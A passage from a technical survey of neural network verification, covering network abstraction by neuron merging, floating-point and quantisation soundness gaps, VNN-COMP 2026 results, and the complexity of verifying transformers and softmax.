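With an hour per property, Reluplex and AI2 proved roughly the same properties on MNIST networks of up to 600 neurons. On a network with six layers of 200, AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, though it found counterexamples to some. AI2 can't disprove a property, so when it fails to prove one, the property may be false or AI2's shapes may be too loose. The brightening test is narrower than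 the usual local robustness test, in which every pixel can change. In Gehr and colleagues' example image, only 84 pixels could vary.

They also used AI2 to compare ways of defending a network against attack. For each of 20 images, they looked for the largest step in the direction of one standard attack at which AI2 could still prove robustness. The average was 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained against a multi-step version of the attack. Some of that gap may reflect how easy each network was to analyse rather than how robust it was. Linear bound propagation later became the more common way to compute such bounds.

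### Merging neurons

Elboher and colleagues shrink the network itself. They assume a single output y and a property of the form "y is at most c". Adding a few neurons can bring other properties, including those with several outputs, into this form. The smaller network must never give a lower output than the original, so if its output never exceeds c, the original's can't either.

To build such a network, they need to know whether increasing a neuron's value raises or lowers y. A neuron may do both, through different connections, so they first split it into copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming connections, so it computes the same value. They divide the outgoing connections among the copies according to the sign of the weight and whether the neuron at the other end raises or lowers y. Each neuron needs at most four copies. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original,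 but each copy affects y in only one direction.

Neurons in the same layer can then be merged if they share one of the four classes. For each neuron in the previous layer, the merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights if they raise y, and the smallest if they lower it. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the original neurons' outgoing weights. Repeating this as often as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

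A larger weight gives a larger sum only if the value it multiplies isn't negative. The outputs of ReLUs never are, but the inputs of the small network can be. If we apply the rule to them anyway, the merged network is 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). At (1, −1) it outputs 0 while the real network outputs 2, so a proof based on it could be wrong. Shifting the inputs solves this. With a = x1 + 1 and b = x2 + 1, both inputs range over [0, 2], and

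    h1 = ReLU(a + b − 2)
    h2 = ReLU(a − b)

Both neurons raise y. The largest weight is 1 for a and 1 for b, and the larger of the two constant offsets is 0. The outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

    y = 2·ReLU(a + b)

The merged network's output can be as large as 8, twice the bound from interval arithmetic. Given the query y > 2.5, a solver might return a = b = 2. The original network outputs 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The only possible refinement is to split the merged neuron, which restores the original network.

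Merging neurons loses less precision when their incoming weights are similar. If the second neuron were ReLU(a + 0.9·b − 2), the merged network would be 2·ReLU(a + b − 2), which exceeds the original by at most 0.2.

Larger networks have many neurons that a refinement could split off. To choose one, Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that represents it. They multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the two neurons' values on the spurious counterexample, and split off the neuron with the largest product. In their example, three original neurons have values of 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has a value of 4. The largest products for the three neurons are 9, 0 and 4, so they split off the first. Since a network allows only finitely many splits, the refinement loop ends as long as the underlying solver terminates.

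### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues ran Marabou on the merged networks and compared this with running it directly on the original ACAS Xu networks, which each have 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs. Each query had a 20-hour limit. The medians cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Solved, Marabou alone | Solved, with merging | Median time, alone | Median time, with merging | Average final size |
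|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 |
| 900 on local robustness, radius 0.1 | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104.4 |

In the first row, merging reduced the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes, although the final networks were larger than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier because many of the original neurons were still merged. Merging can also make ReLUs stable, which may be another reason. Taking the largest weights increases a neuron's input and may leave it always on, while taking the smallest may leave it always off. In the small network, ReLU(a + b) is always on because a and b are never negative, so the solver has no cases to split. As the mixed-integer results showed, the number of unstable ReLUs predicts difficulty much better than the total number.

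This might also explain why merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping once the smaller network broke the property on some sample input, even when the extra merging led to more rounds of refinement. The researchers had expected stopping earlier to be better because it should leave less to refine.

Merging gave an answer almost immediately on most robustness queries, but it failed on 88 that Marabou solved without merging. A user could run both versions in parallel and stop when either one finishes.

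### Other ways to shrink a network

Prabhakar and Afzal's interval neural networks replace single weights with ranges. As Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) explain in *Abstract Neural Networks*, the output for a given input is then the set of all outputs you can get by picking one weight from each range. If we merge h1 and h2 this way, the new neuron has a weight of 1 for x1, any weight from −1 to 1 for x2, and an outgoing weight of 2. y then lies between 0 and 4, and the inputs don't need to be shifted.

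The guarantee for interval networks applies only to ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur show how it can fail with a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs. In one example, a network has one input x, two hidden neurons that receive x and −x, and outputs that include the value of each neuron. At x = 1, these two outputs are 1 and −0.5. Merging the neurons makes both outputs non-negative multiples of the same value, so they can't have opposite signs, and the interval network misses the real output.

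Sotoudeh and Thakur prove exactly which activation functions allow this kind of merging, and describe how to adapt it for common functions that don't. Their abstract neural networks can describe the possible weights more precisely than a separate range for each weight. For example, an octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of weights. They aim to provide a theoretical foundation that lets others try new combinations without proving soundness again each time.

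*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to the method of Elboher and colleagues. Its tool, NARv, needs only two classes of neuron, those that raise the output and those that lower it, so the initial splitting at most doubles the network. NARv can merge neurons or "freeze" one, which means deleting it and using a known bound in place of its value. In the small network, freezing h2 at its upper bound of 2 leaves y = h1 + 2, which is at most 4, compared with 8 from merging. At each step, NARv picks the operation that loses the least accuracy. Undoing these operations in an arbitrary order could make the abstraction unsound, so NARv tracks which ones depend on others.

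Ladner and Althoff added another kind of merging to the verifier CORA in 2023. This method removes neurons with similar bounds over the input region and adds a range to the next layer's offsets to cover their possible contributions.

| Method | What replaces the removed neurons | Guarantee | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest weights | One neuron | Output never below the original's; refinement eventually settles the query | Up to 4 times larger at first, then as few as 4 neurons per hidden layer |
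| NARv | One neuron, or a bound | Same, within the input region | Up to twice as large at first; on ACAS Xu, 210 to 271 of 300 hidden neurons when solved |
| Interval weights | One neuron with a range for each weight | Outputs include the original's, for ReLU; no refinement | As few as one neuron per hidden layer |
| Abstract neural networks | One neuron with a more general set of weights | Outputs include the original's, for suitable activation functions | As few as one neuron per hidden layer |
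| CORA's merging | A range added to the next layer's offsets | Outputs include the original's, within the input region; refinement possible | Depends on the neurons' bounds |

All these methods can make a network very small, but its size when the solver can prove the property matters more.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) applied abstraction and refinement to convolutional networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*. Liu and colleagues consider recurrent networks an open problem.

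### Proofs that pass through an abstraction

When a verifier produces a proof for a separate program to check, a proof about the smaller network alone isn't enough, because a bug in the merging step could have produced a network that doesn't cover the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore propose a proof in two parts:

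    If the smaller network has no counterexample, neither does the original.
    The smaller network has no counterexample.

Marabou can already produce proofs of the second statement. For the first, they work out a method for networks that CORA has merged.

The small network shows what such a proof has to contain. Since x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 2], h2 always lies in [0, 2]. We can therefore remove it and write

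    y = h1 + p,   0 ≤ p ≤ 2

For every input, some allowed value of p equals the real h2, so the smaller network covers the original. Checking this takes only interval arithmetic. The solver must then prove the property for the smaller network, which has one ReLU and an output of at most 4. That bound proves "y is at most 5" but not "y is at most 2.5". Removing h1 in the same way leaves no ReLUs and gives only the interval bound, 0 to 4.

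In a deeper network, the checker repeats this layer by layer. It confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each added range equals the removed neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. It needs the original query and the smaller network, but not the program that did the merging. It can use exact arithmetic, which is slower but avoids rounding errors. Marabou doesn't normally accept a range as an offset, so the encoding either uses two inequalities or adds an extra input such as p.

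Proofs take time and memory to produce, so the method first runs an ordinary verifier on the smaller network. It generates both parts of the proof only if the verifier returns "unsatisfiable". If either part fails, it refines the network and tries again.

The 2025 paper predicts that these proofs will be shorter, because Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits and smaller networks should need fewer. The prediction is plausible but untested, since the paper leaves implementation and evaluation for later. However, a network that approximates the original more loosely can need more splits, because the bounds in each branch are less likely to prove the property.

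### When merging is worth the effort

Liu and colleagues tested NARv against the method of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz on the ACAS Xu networks, using Marabou as the solver for both. They used 900 robustness queries at each radius, with a one-hour limit per query. The older method began by merging as far as possible.

| Radius | Solved, NARv | Solved, older method | Average hidden neurons, NARv | Average hidden neurons, older method |
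|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 884 | 271 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 731 | 210 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 368 | 212 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 233 | 229 | 684 |

The original networks have 300 hidden neurons. By the time the older method solved a query, refinement had usually restored more than 600, out of a maximum of 1,200. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the initial splitting of each neuron into four copies.

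These results are hard to reconcile with the average of 104 neurons that Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz reported for robustness at a radius of 0.1. They allowed 20 hours per query instead of one, but their median time was a small fraction of a second, so the longer limit can't explain most of the difference. They also made queries easier by choosing inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best and comparing only those two. Perhaps the later test used harder inputs or a different scale for the radius.

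On image classifiers, NARv was most useful for hard queries. Given ten hours per query, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 MNIST queries at a radius of 0.05, and with NARv it solved 20. At a radius of 0.02, both versions solved all 25, but NARv increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds. On 48 CIFAR-10 queries, NARv raised the number solved from 16 to 34 with Marabou, and from 1 to 21 with Planet, Rüdiger Ehlers's solver.

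These tests show that merging can help an SMT-based solver, but they don't compare it with the leading branch-and-bound verifiers. Liu and colleagues describe Marabou as the most efficient tool in VNN-COMP 2021, although α,β-CROWN won that year. The ACAS Xu results from 2026 suggest that merging would be much slower than those verifiers. The median time with merging was about 17 minutes on queries that included distant intruders, while PyRAT took less than three seconds on similar queries. Newer hardware is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

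Branch and bound also keeps most of its work when it splits on a ReLU, whereas the methods described here start a new query on a larger network after splitting a merged neuron. Removing stable ReLUs saves branch and bound little, because it never needs to split on them.

Merging could still be combined with bound-based methods, since any sound verifier that returns counterexamples can solve the merged networks. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work. CORA supports merging, but its VNN-COMP 2026 results don't show whether merging helped. A direct test would run the same branch-and-bound verifier with and without merging, and compare the number of unstable ReLUs and the total time, including every round of refinement.

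## Quantised and floating-point networks, where the encoding gets the arithmetic wrong

A proof about a relaxed or merged network also holds for the original network, but so far "the original network" has meant a set of equations over the real numbers. The program that runs in a car or a malware filter rounds its results to a limited number of digits, so it computes a slightly different function.

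### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks often run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. Every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits exactly. The next number that fits is 16,777,218, so the computer has to round when it adds 1:

    16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,216

The order of operations can therefore change the result:

    (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
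    (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Over the real numbers, both lines equal 1. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the equations satisfy a property requiring the result to be at least 0.5, but a program that adds in the order of the upper line will violate it. In 64-bit arithmetic both lines give 1, but the same problem occurs when the numbers reach 2⁵³.

The person who deploys a network rarely chooses the order of additions. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, so the order can depend on the hardware and the software library, and can even change between runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore treats the deployed network's output as depending on its environment as well as its weights. If the environment varies at random, the paper requires the property to hold for every output that could occur.

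In the small network, no value exceeds 2, and 32-bit rounding changes y by less than a millionth, which is too little to raise it from 2 to 2.5. Rounding matters when a property holds by a tiny margin, or when large numbers nearly cancel, as they do in the sums above.

### Proofs that failed on the running program

According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method for finding inputs that break certified properties on the running network works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited another weakness: numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver that a complete verifier relied on. A solver with exact arithmetic would fix that weakness, but its proofs would still be about the network's equations rather than the program that computes them.

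Szász and colleagues designed networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of operations used in deployment. The real-number version of such a network behaves well, but the deployed version can misclassify most inputs. Every verifier they tested, including those that are sound over the reals, failed to give correct bounds for the deployed versions.

An attacker chose the weights of these networks and knew where the networks would run. The result is a serious warning for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show how often proofs fail for ordinarily trained networks. Testing helps against this particular threat if the tests run on the deployed system, because the bad behaviour doesn't need a special input.

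Other kinds of certificate have the same gap. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) considers certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Rounding makes a program's output change in small jumps, so over very short distances the rate of change can exceed a limit that holds for the equations.

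### Encoding the rounding exactly

A quantised network rounds much more coarsely because it stores its numbers in a few bits, often eight, to save memory and computing time. Suppose the small network's hardware rounds each weighted sum to the nearest whole number and rounds halves up. At the input (1, 0.5), the sums 1.5 and 0.5 become 2 and 1, so y is 3 and the property "y is at most 2.5" fails. If the hardware keeps one binary digit after the point, rounding can raise each sum by at most 0.25, and the property holds. It also holds if the hardware always rounds down, however few digits it keeps.

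In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that satisfied or violated its specification depending on the number of bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reports that Giacobbe et al. also observed such discrepancies in networks found in practice. A proof for the real-number or 32-bit version therefore gives no guarantee for the 8-bit version.

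The alternative is to write the rounding into the constraints. Take a neuron with two inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and with weights 90 and −51 and an offset of 200:

    s = 90·x1 − 51·x2 + 200
    r = ⌊s / 64⌋
    y = max(0, min(255, r))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The last line is the quantised form of ReLU, which clamps the result to the range that eight bits can hold.

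| x1 | x2 | s | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 13,100 | 204 | 204 |
| 255 | 0 | 23,150 | 361 | 255 |
| 0 | 200 | −10,000 | −157 | 0 |

Each variable in a bit-vector formula is a fixed-length string of bits, so dividing by 64 and rounding down means dropping the last six bits. An SMT solver for bit-vectors can translate the whole formula into Boolean logic and pass it to a SAT engine. The order of addition no longer matters, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the variables are wide enough.

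Linear programming helps little with this encoding because y rises from 0 to 255 in steps, each a separate linear piece, while an ordinary ReLU has only two pieces. Encoding 32-bit floating-point arithmetic exactly is even harder, and Henzinger and colleagues call the methods for it extremely inefficient.

Networks with 1-bit weights or activations are a special case, because a SAT solver can handle them directly. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 robustness queries about traffic-sign classifiers with such layers. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45.

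### Why quantised networks are harder in theory

Verifying a neural network over the reals is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard if the property can be any formula in a certain bit-vector logic. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and its hardest problems are widely believed to be harder than anything in NP.

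The proof turns a logical formula with "for every" and "there is" into a network. In the formula "for every a there is a b that differs from a", a can be 0 or 1, and a 2-bit vector can hold both cases, so a becomes 01. The solver can set b to 10, which differs from 01 in both positions, so the formula is true. In the formula "there is a b that differs from every a", b must be the same in both cases, so it can only be 00 or 11. Each agrees with 01 in one position, so the formula is false. In both examples, one comparison of two vectors checks all the cases together.

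With k "for every" variables, the vectors need 2ᵏ bits. Writing them out would make the query exponentially long, but the query only needs to include their width, which the logic allows in binary. A width of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 101 digits. The logic also has operations that act on every position of such a vector at once. These features don't make the problem PSPACE-hard by themselves, since deciding whether a formula in this logic has a solution is only NP-complete. The hardness also depends on the network, which produces constant vectors such as 01 and encodes the possible choices for b.

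Henzinger and colleagues think the theorem partly explains why tools for quantised networks had handled only small ones. They also note that ordinary properties, such as comparisons between scores, don't need such an expressive logic. The theorem seems even less relevant to a network whose widths are fixed at, say, 8 bits for neurons and 32 for sums, because counterexamples are short enough to check quickly and the problem is still in NP. The practical difficulty more likely comes from the staircases and the size of the Boolean formula.

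### Making the bit-vector encoding smaller

Giacobbe and colleagues had already encoded whole networks as single bit-vector formulas, and found that dropping one bit from every variable halved the solver's running time on average. Henzinger and colleagues shrink these formulas by first using interval arithmetic to bound the values in the quantised network. If each input of the 8-bit neuron can differ by up to 2 from (200, 100), then s lies between 12,818 and 13,382, and r between 200 and 209.

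Since r can't leave the range from 0 to 255, the clamp has no effect and the encoding can replace it with y = r. The bounds also show that 15 bits are enough for s, whereas the older encoding reserves 18 for a sum of two 8-bit products. Reusing multiplications improves the encoding further. If one neuron needs 3·x and another needs 6·x, the encoding gets 6·x by shifting the bits of 3·x one place to the left.

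They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 96 hidden neurons, using the SMT solver Boolector. The table shows how many robustness queries Boolector solved using the older encoding with two different SAT engines, and using the improved encoding with CaDiCaL.

| Radius | Queries | Older encoding, Lingeling | Older encoding, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
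| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

With CaDiCaL, the median time for a solved query fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. The speed-up of "three orders of magnitude" that Henzinger and colleagues report holds only against Lingeling, whose median was 8,803 seconds. But these medians leave out timeouts, and the improved encoding solved many queries that the older one couldn't, so the comparison probably understates the gain.

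Almost all of the gain comes from simplifying the clamps, so the bounds help most by removing cases, as they do with unstable ReLUs. Without this simplification, the number of solved queries drops from 318 to 88, fewer than the 115 the older encoding solved with CaDiCaL. Without the narrower variables it drops only to 315, and without the shared multiplications to 316. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two changes create dependencies between variables that make Boolector's fast initial search less effective.

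A network with 96 hidden neurons is still tiny compared with the image classifiers that mixed-integer solvers had already handled over the reals.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier for floating-point networks can avoid an exact encoding by making its bounds slightly too wide. Whenever it adds two ranges, it rounds the new lower end down and the new upper end up. For the two sums from the beginning of this section, this gives

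    (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216   lies in [0, 2]
    (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1   lies in [1, 1]

Both ranges contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier adds in the order of the lower line and the program in the order of the upper one, the program returns 0, which is outside the verifier's range. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always covers the real-number result. To guarantee that its range also covers the deployed result, the verifier must determine which orders of addition produce the smallest and largest outputs. Trying every order is infeasible, because there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron in the first layer of an MNIST classifier may add 784.

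Numerical analysis gives an error margin that holds for any order of addition. If all additions use 32-bit arithmetic, the computed sum of n numbers differs from the true sum by at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. In the example this margin is about 4, so the range becomes roughly [−3, 5], which includes both possible results but is too wide to prove that the result is positive. For 784 terms of at most 0.1 each, the margin is less than 0.004. The loss of precision may therefore be modest for a network with ordinary weights, although the margins accumulate from layer to layer.

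Outward rounding also takes time, because the two ends of each range must be rounded in opposite directions, while fast matrix routines normally round everything to the nearest floating-point number. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally for the deployed network than for the equations, and they know of no verifier that achieves it for the deployed network when the order of operations varies at random.

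PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. It placed third in VNN-COMP 2026 on a machine with a GPU, so that result doesn't show how much the guarantee would reduce its performance.

Quantised networks are easier to cover this way. In the 8-bit neuron, r is always less than 1 below s/64, so a verifier can replace the rounding with the linear inequalities s/64 − 1 ≤ r ≤ s/64. Proofs based on this relaxation hold for the program. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which quantised networks use, as a possible route to sound verification of deployed networks.

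### Borderline counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026

The competition's organisers check whether a counterexample is valid by running the network. Because the run involves rounding, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the query. In the small network, "y is at most 2" is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would allow x1 = 1.0001, and then y can be 2.0002. One tool could prove the property while another submitted a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

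In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They ran each counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and checked the outputs. If an output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, they put the counterexample in a separate class. Counterexamples in this class earned full points, but the organisers couldn't use them to penalise a tool that had proved the property.

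Two tools can therefore still both earn points for contradictory answers. Suppose the property is "y is less than 2.00005", which is true. At (1, 0) the output is 2, within 0.0001 of a violation. A tool that submits this input as a counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that proves the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the choice of software makes such verdicts reproducible but can't make them independent of the implementation.

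### Wrong answers in the 2026 results

The results also give the number of answers in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on text classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
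| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, which include Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Ladner and colleagues don't attribute any of these errors to rounding, and some have other explanations. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer says its proofs are unsound.

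The counts may also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 queries about small image transformers, ACT claimed to have proved all 200, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The scores therefore don't show whether ACT's result is a real advance or includes false proofs.

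SoundnessBench is an attempt to close this gap. The α,β-CROWN team built its 60 queries around two image-sized networks and hid counterexamples in some of the queries that standard attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. If a verifier claims a proof on one of those queries, the known counterexample shows that the claim is wrong.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
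| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

At least 45 of the 60 properties are false, yet SuperSimple, which uses only PGD to search for counterexamples, found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, but it lost as many points for its one wrong answer as it gained for 15 right ones, and Vibecheck won the benchmark.

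SoundnessBench can expose bugs in a verifier, but the organisers check its counterexamples in the same fixed software environment as every other counterexample. A verifier could pass without penalty and still miss the behaviour that Szász and colleagues hid in the deployment environment. In the long term, the organisers want to require a checkable certificate for every proof, but this would have the same limit unless the certificate also covered rounding in the deployed program.

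## Transformers, with their exponentials, products and size

Apart from a few sigmoid networks, the networks discussed so far consist almost entirely of weighted sums and piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Transformers, which are used in today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiply computed values together, take exponentials and divide. Linear constraints can't describe any of these operations exactly, no matter how many cases a solver examines.

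### Attention as equations

A transformer works on a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called a query q, a key k and a value v, by multiplying the token's vector by three tables of trained weights. Token i's output is then

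    s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
    w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))
    output_i = w_i1·v_1 + … + w_in·v_n

The score s_ij measures how relevant token j is to token i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The second line applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so the result is linear in the input. In the first and third lines here, both factors depend on the input, and the second line needs an exponential and a division. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, so the encoding needs another division and a square root. A verifier can drop a softmax at the end of a classifier, but not one inside an attention layer, because the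 next step uses the attention weights themselves.

### Adding the exponential to real arithmetic

Products make a query slower to solve, but it can still be solved in principle. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He also asked whether such an algorithm exists when the exponential function is added, and the question is still open. In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie showed that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

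Exact ties cause the trouble. Suppose the property is "y is less than c", and the largest value of y is a long expression with many exponentials that agrees with c to a thousand digits. Computing more digits will eventually reveal any difference between the two numbers, but it can never confirm that they are equal. ReLU networks with rational weights avoid the problem because their largest output over a box is also rational, so a computer can compare it exactly.

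*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), by Omri Isac and colleagues, proves that neural network verification can be exactly as hard as Tarski's question. For networks with a particular set of piecewise-smooth activation functions, an algorithm that answers every query exists if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. One part of the connection is easy to see. If h is the sigmoid of z, then

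    exp(z) = h / (1 − h)

so a constraint on a sigmoid is also a constraint on an exponential.

The difficulty disappears if an approximate answer is enough. Isac and colleagues distinguish verification from reachability, which means finding the largest and smallest outputs. They cite an earlier result that reachability with some allowed error is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks, so the exponential doesn't put the approximate problem in a harder class. The deployed network also rounds its numbers, so it has finitely many possible inputs of a given length, and a verifier could in principle settle any query by trying them all. The open problem therefore limits what a verifier can guarantee about the exact equations, and has little to do with how long a typical query takes.

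### Text of any length

A local robustness query fixes the number of tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), by Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, studies the broader question of whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input at all. An encoder turns an input into vectors that can be used to classify it, while a decoder generates output. The paper excludes decoders because models with both parts are so expressive that almost all such questions are easily seen to be undecidable. Any hardness result for encoders also applies to these larger models.

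If the input can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can answer the question in every case for encoders as theorists usually define them. This undecidability holds however Tarski's problem is resolved. Proofs of this kind typically use the input to record a computation and the network to check each step. With no limit on length, the input can record any computation that halts, so deciding whether some input passes the check amounts to deciding whether a program halts.

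The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width numbers, as on real hardware. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange attribute this to the limited attention that such numbers allow. For example, if an encoder spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, which rounds to 0 in arithmetic with eight binary digits after the point, so none of the tokens contributes to the attention output. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard in some of the settings they study, and solvable in NEXPTIME in others. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is only widely believed of NP-complete problems.

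These theorems apply to statements such as "no message of any length gets past this filter". They have little relevance to a robustness query on a single 20-word sentence. If the length and the number width are both small, the problem is in NP, as it is for quantised networks of fixed width.

### Sigmoids in an interval-based SMT solver

An SMT solver can work with exponentials without a complete theory of them if it gives up exact solutions. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) use iSAT, the successor to the HySAT solver that Pulina and Tacchella used for their rectangles. iSAT keeps an interval for every variable and alternates between deductions, which use the constraints to narrow the intervals, and decisions, which split one interval in two and continue with one half.

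If h = sigmoid(z), with z between −2 and 2 and h constrained to be at least 0.6, then h can be at most sigmoid(2), or about 0.881, because the sigmoid is increasing. Inverting the sigmoid shows that z must be at least 0.405. If an interval becomes empty, the current choices contradict one another and the solver tries the other half of the split. The solver also rounds every bound outwards.

If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. Otherwise iSAT often returns only a candidate solution, a set of small intervals that may or may not contain a counterexample, and someone has to examine it further. Because iSAT can return this inconclusive answer, it doesn't need an algorithm for Tarski's problem.

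Grundt and colleagues compared three encodings of the sigmoid. The first builds it from operations iSAT already had, as 1 = h·(1 + exp(−z)). The second adds a dedicated rule for the whole function. The third encloses the curve in boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, with an unbounded box at each end, giving 34 if-then statements per neuron. The boxes were clearly the slowest, and the dedicated rule was never slower than the formula. The two faster encodings should give the same intervals, because h and z each appear only once in the formula. The dedicated rule therefore probably saves steps without improving precision.

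The boxes were meant to make the solver's work easier by replacing a curve with simple inequalities, but here they hindered it more than the curve did. The networks in this line of work are small, though. Grundt and colleagues say earlier results for nonlinear networks covered 20 to 300 nodes, and they had to improve iSAT's preprocessing because it was too slow on the network formulas.

### Two tokens and a lost constraint

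iSAT's operations include products and exponentials, so one could write attention for it directly. The intervals would still lose information, as a layer with two tokens shows. Let the scores s1 and s2 each lie anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], independently, and let the values v1 and v2 lie in [0, 1]. Then

    w1 = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)),   w2 = exp(s2) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2))
    y  = w1·v1 + w2·v2

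The property is "y is at most 1.1". It holds, because y is an average of two numbers that are at most 1.

Interval arithmetic on the formula as written puts exp(s1) between 0.607 and 1.649 and the sum of exponentials between 1.213 and 3.297. Dividing gives a weight of up to 1.359, which is impossible for a softmax weight. The error comes from treating exp(s1) in the numerator and exp(s1) in the denominator as unrelated. Dividing both by exp(s1) first solves this:

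    w1 = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1))

Each score now appears once, and the result is the exact range, from 0.269 to 0.731.

The bound on y is still too loose. With each weight at most 0.731 and each value at most 1, the upper bound is 1.462. The weights can't both be 0.731 because they add up to 1, but bounding them separately ignores this constraint. The bound gets looser as the number of tokens grows. With ten tokens and the same range of scores, a single weight can reach 0.232, so the upper bound becomes 2.32.

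### Straight lines for softmax

Linear bound propagation recovers most of the lost constraint by bounding each weight in terms of the scores. With two tokens, w1 is the sigmoid of s1 − s2, which lies in [−1, 1]. On that range,

    w1 ≤ 0.505 + 0.236·(s1 − s2)
    w2 ≤ 0.505 − 0.236·(s1 − s2)

Adding the two lines cancels the scores and shows that w1 + w2 is at most 1.01. The lines are slightly loose because the sigmoid is curved, and they loosen as the range of scores grows.

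The verifier also has to bound the products. For a weight w between l and u and a value v between 0 and 1, two planes lie above the surface w·v:

    w·v ≤ w − l·(1 − v)
    w·v ≤ u·v

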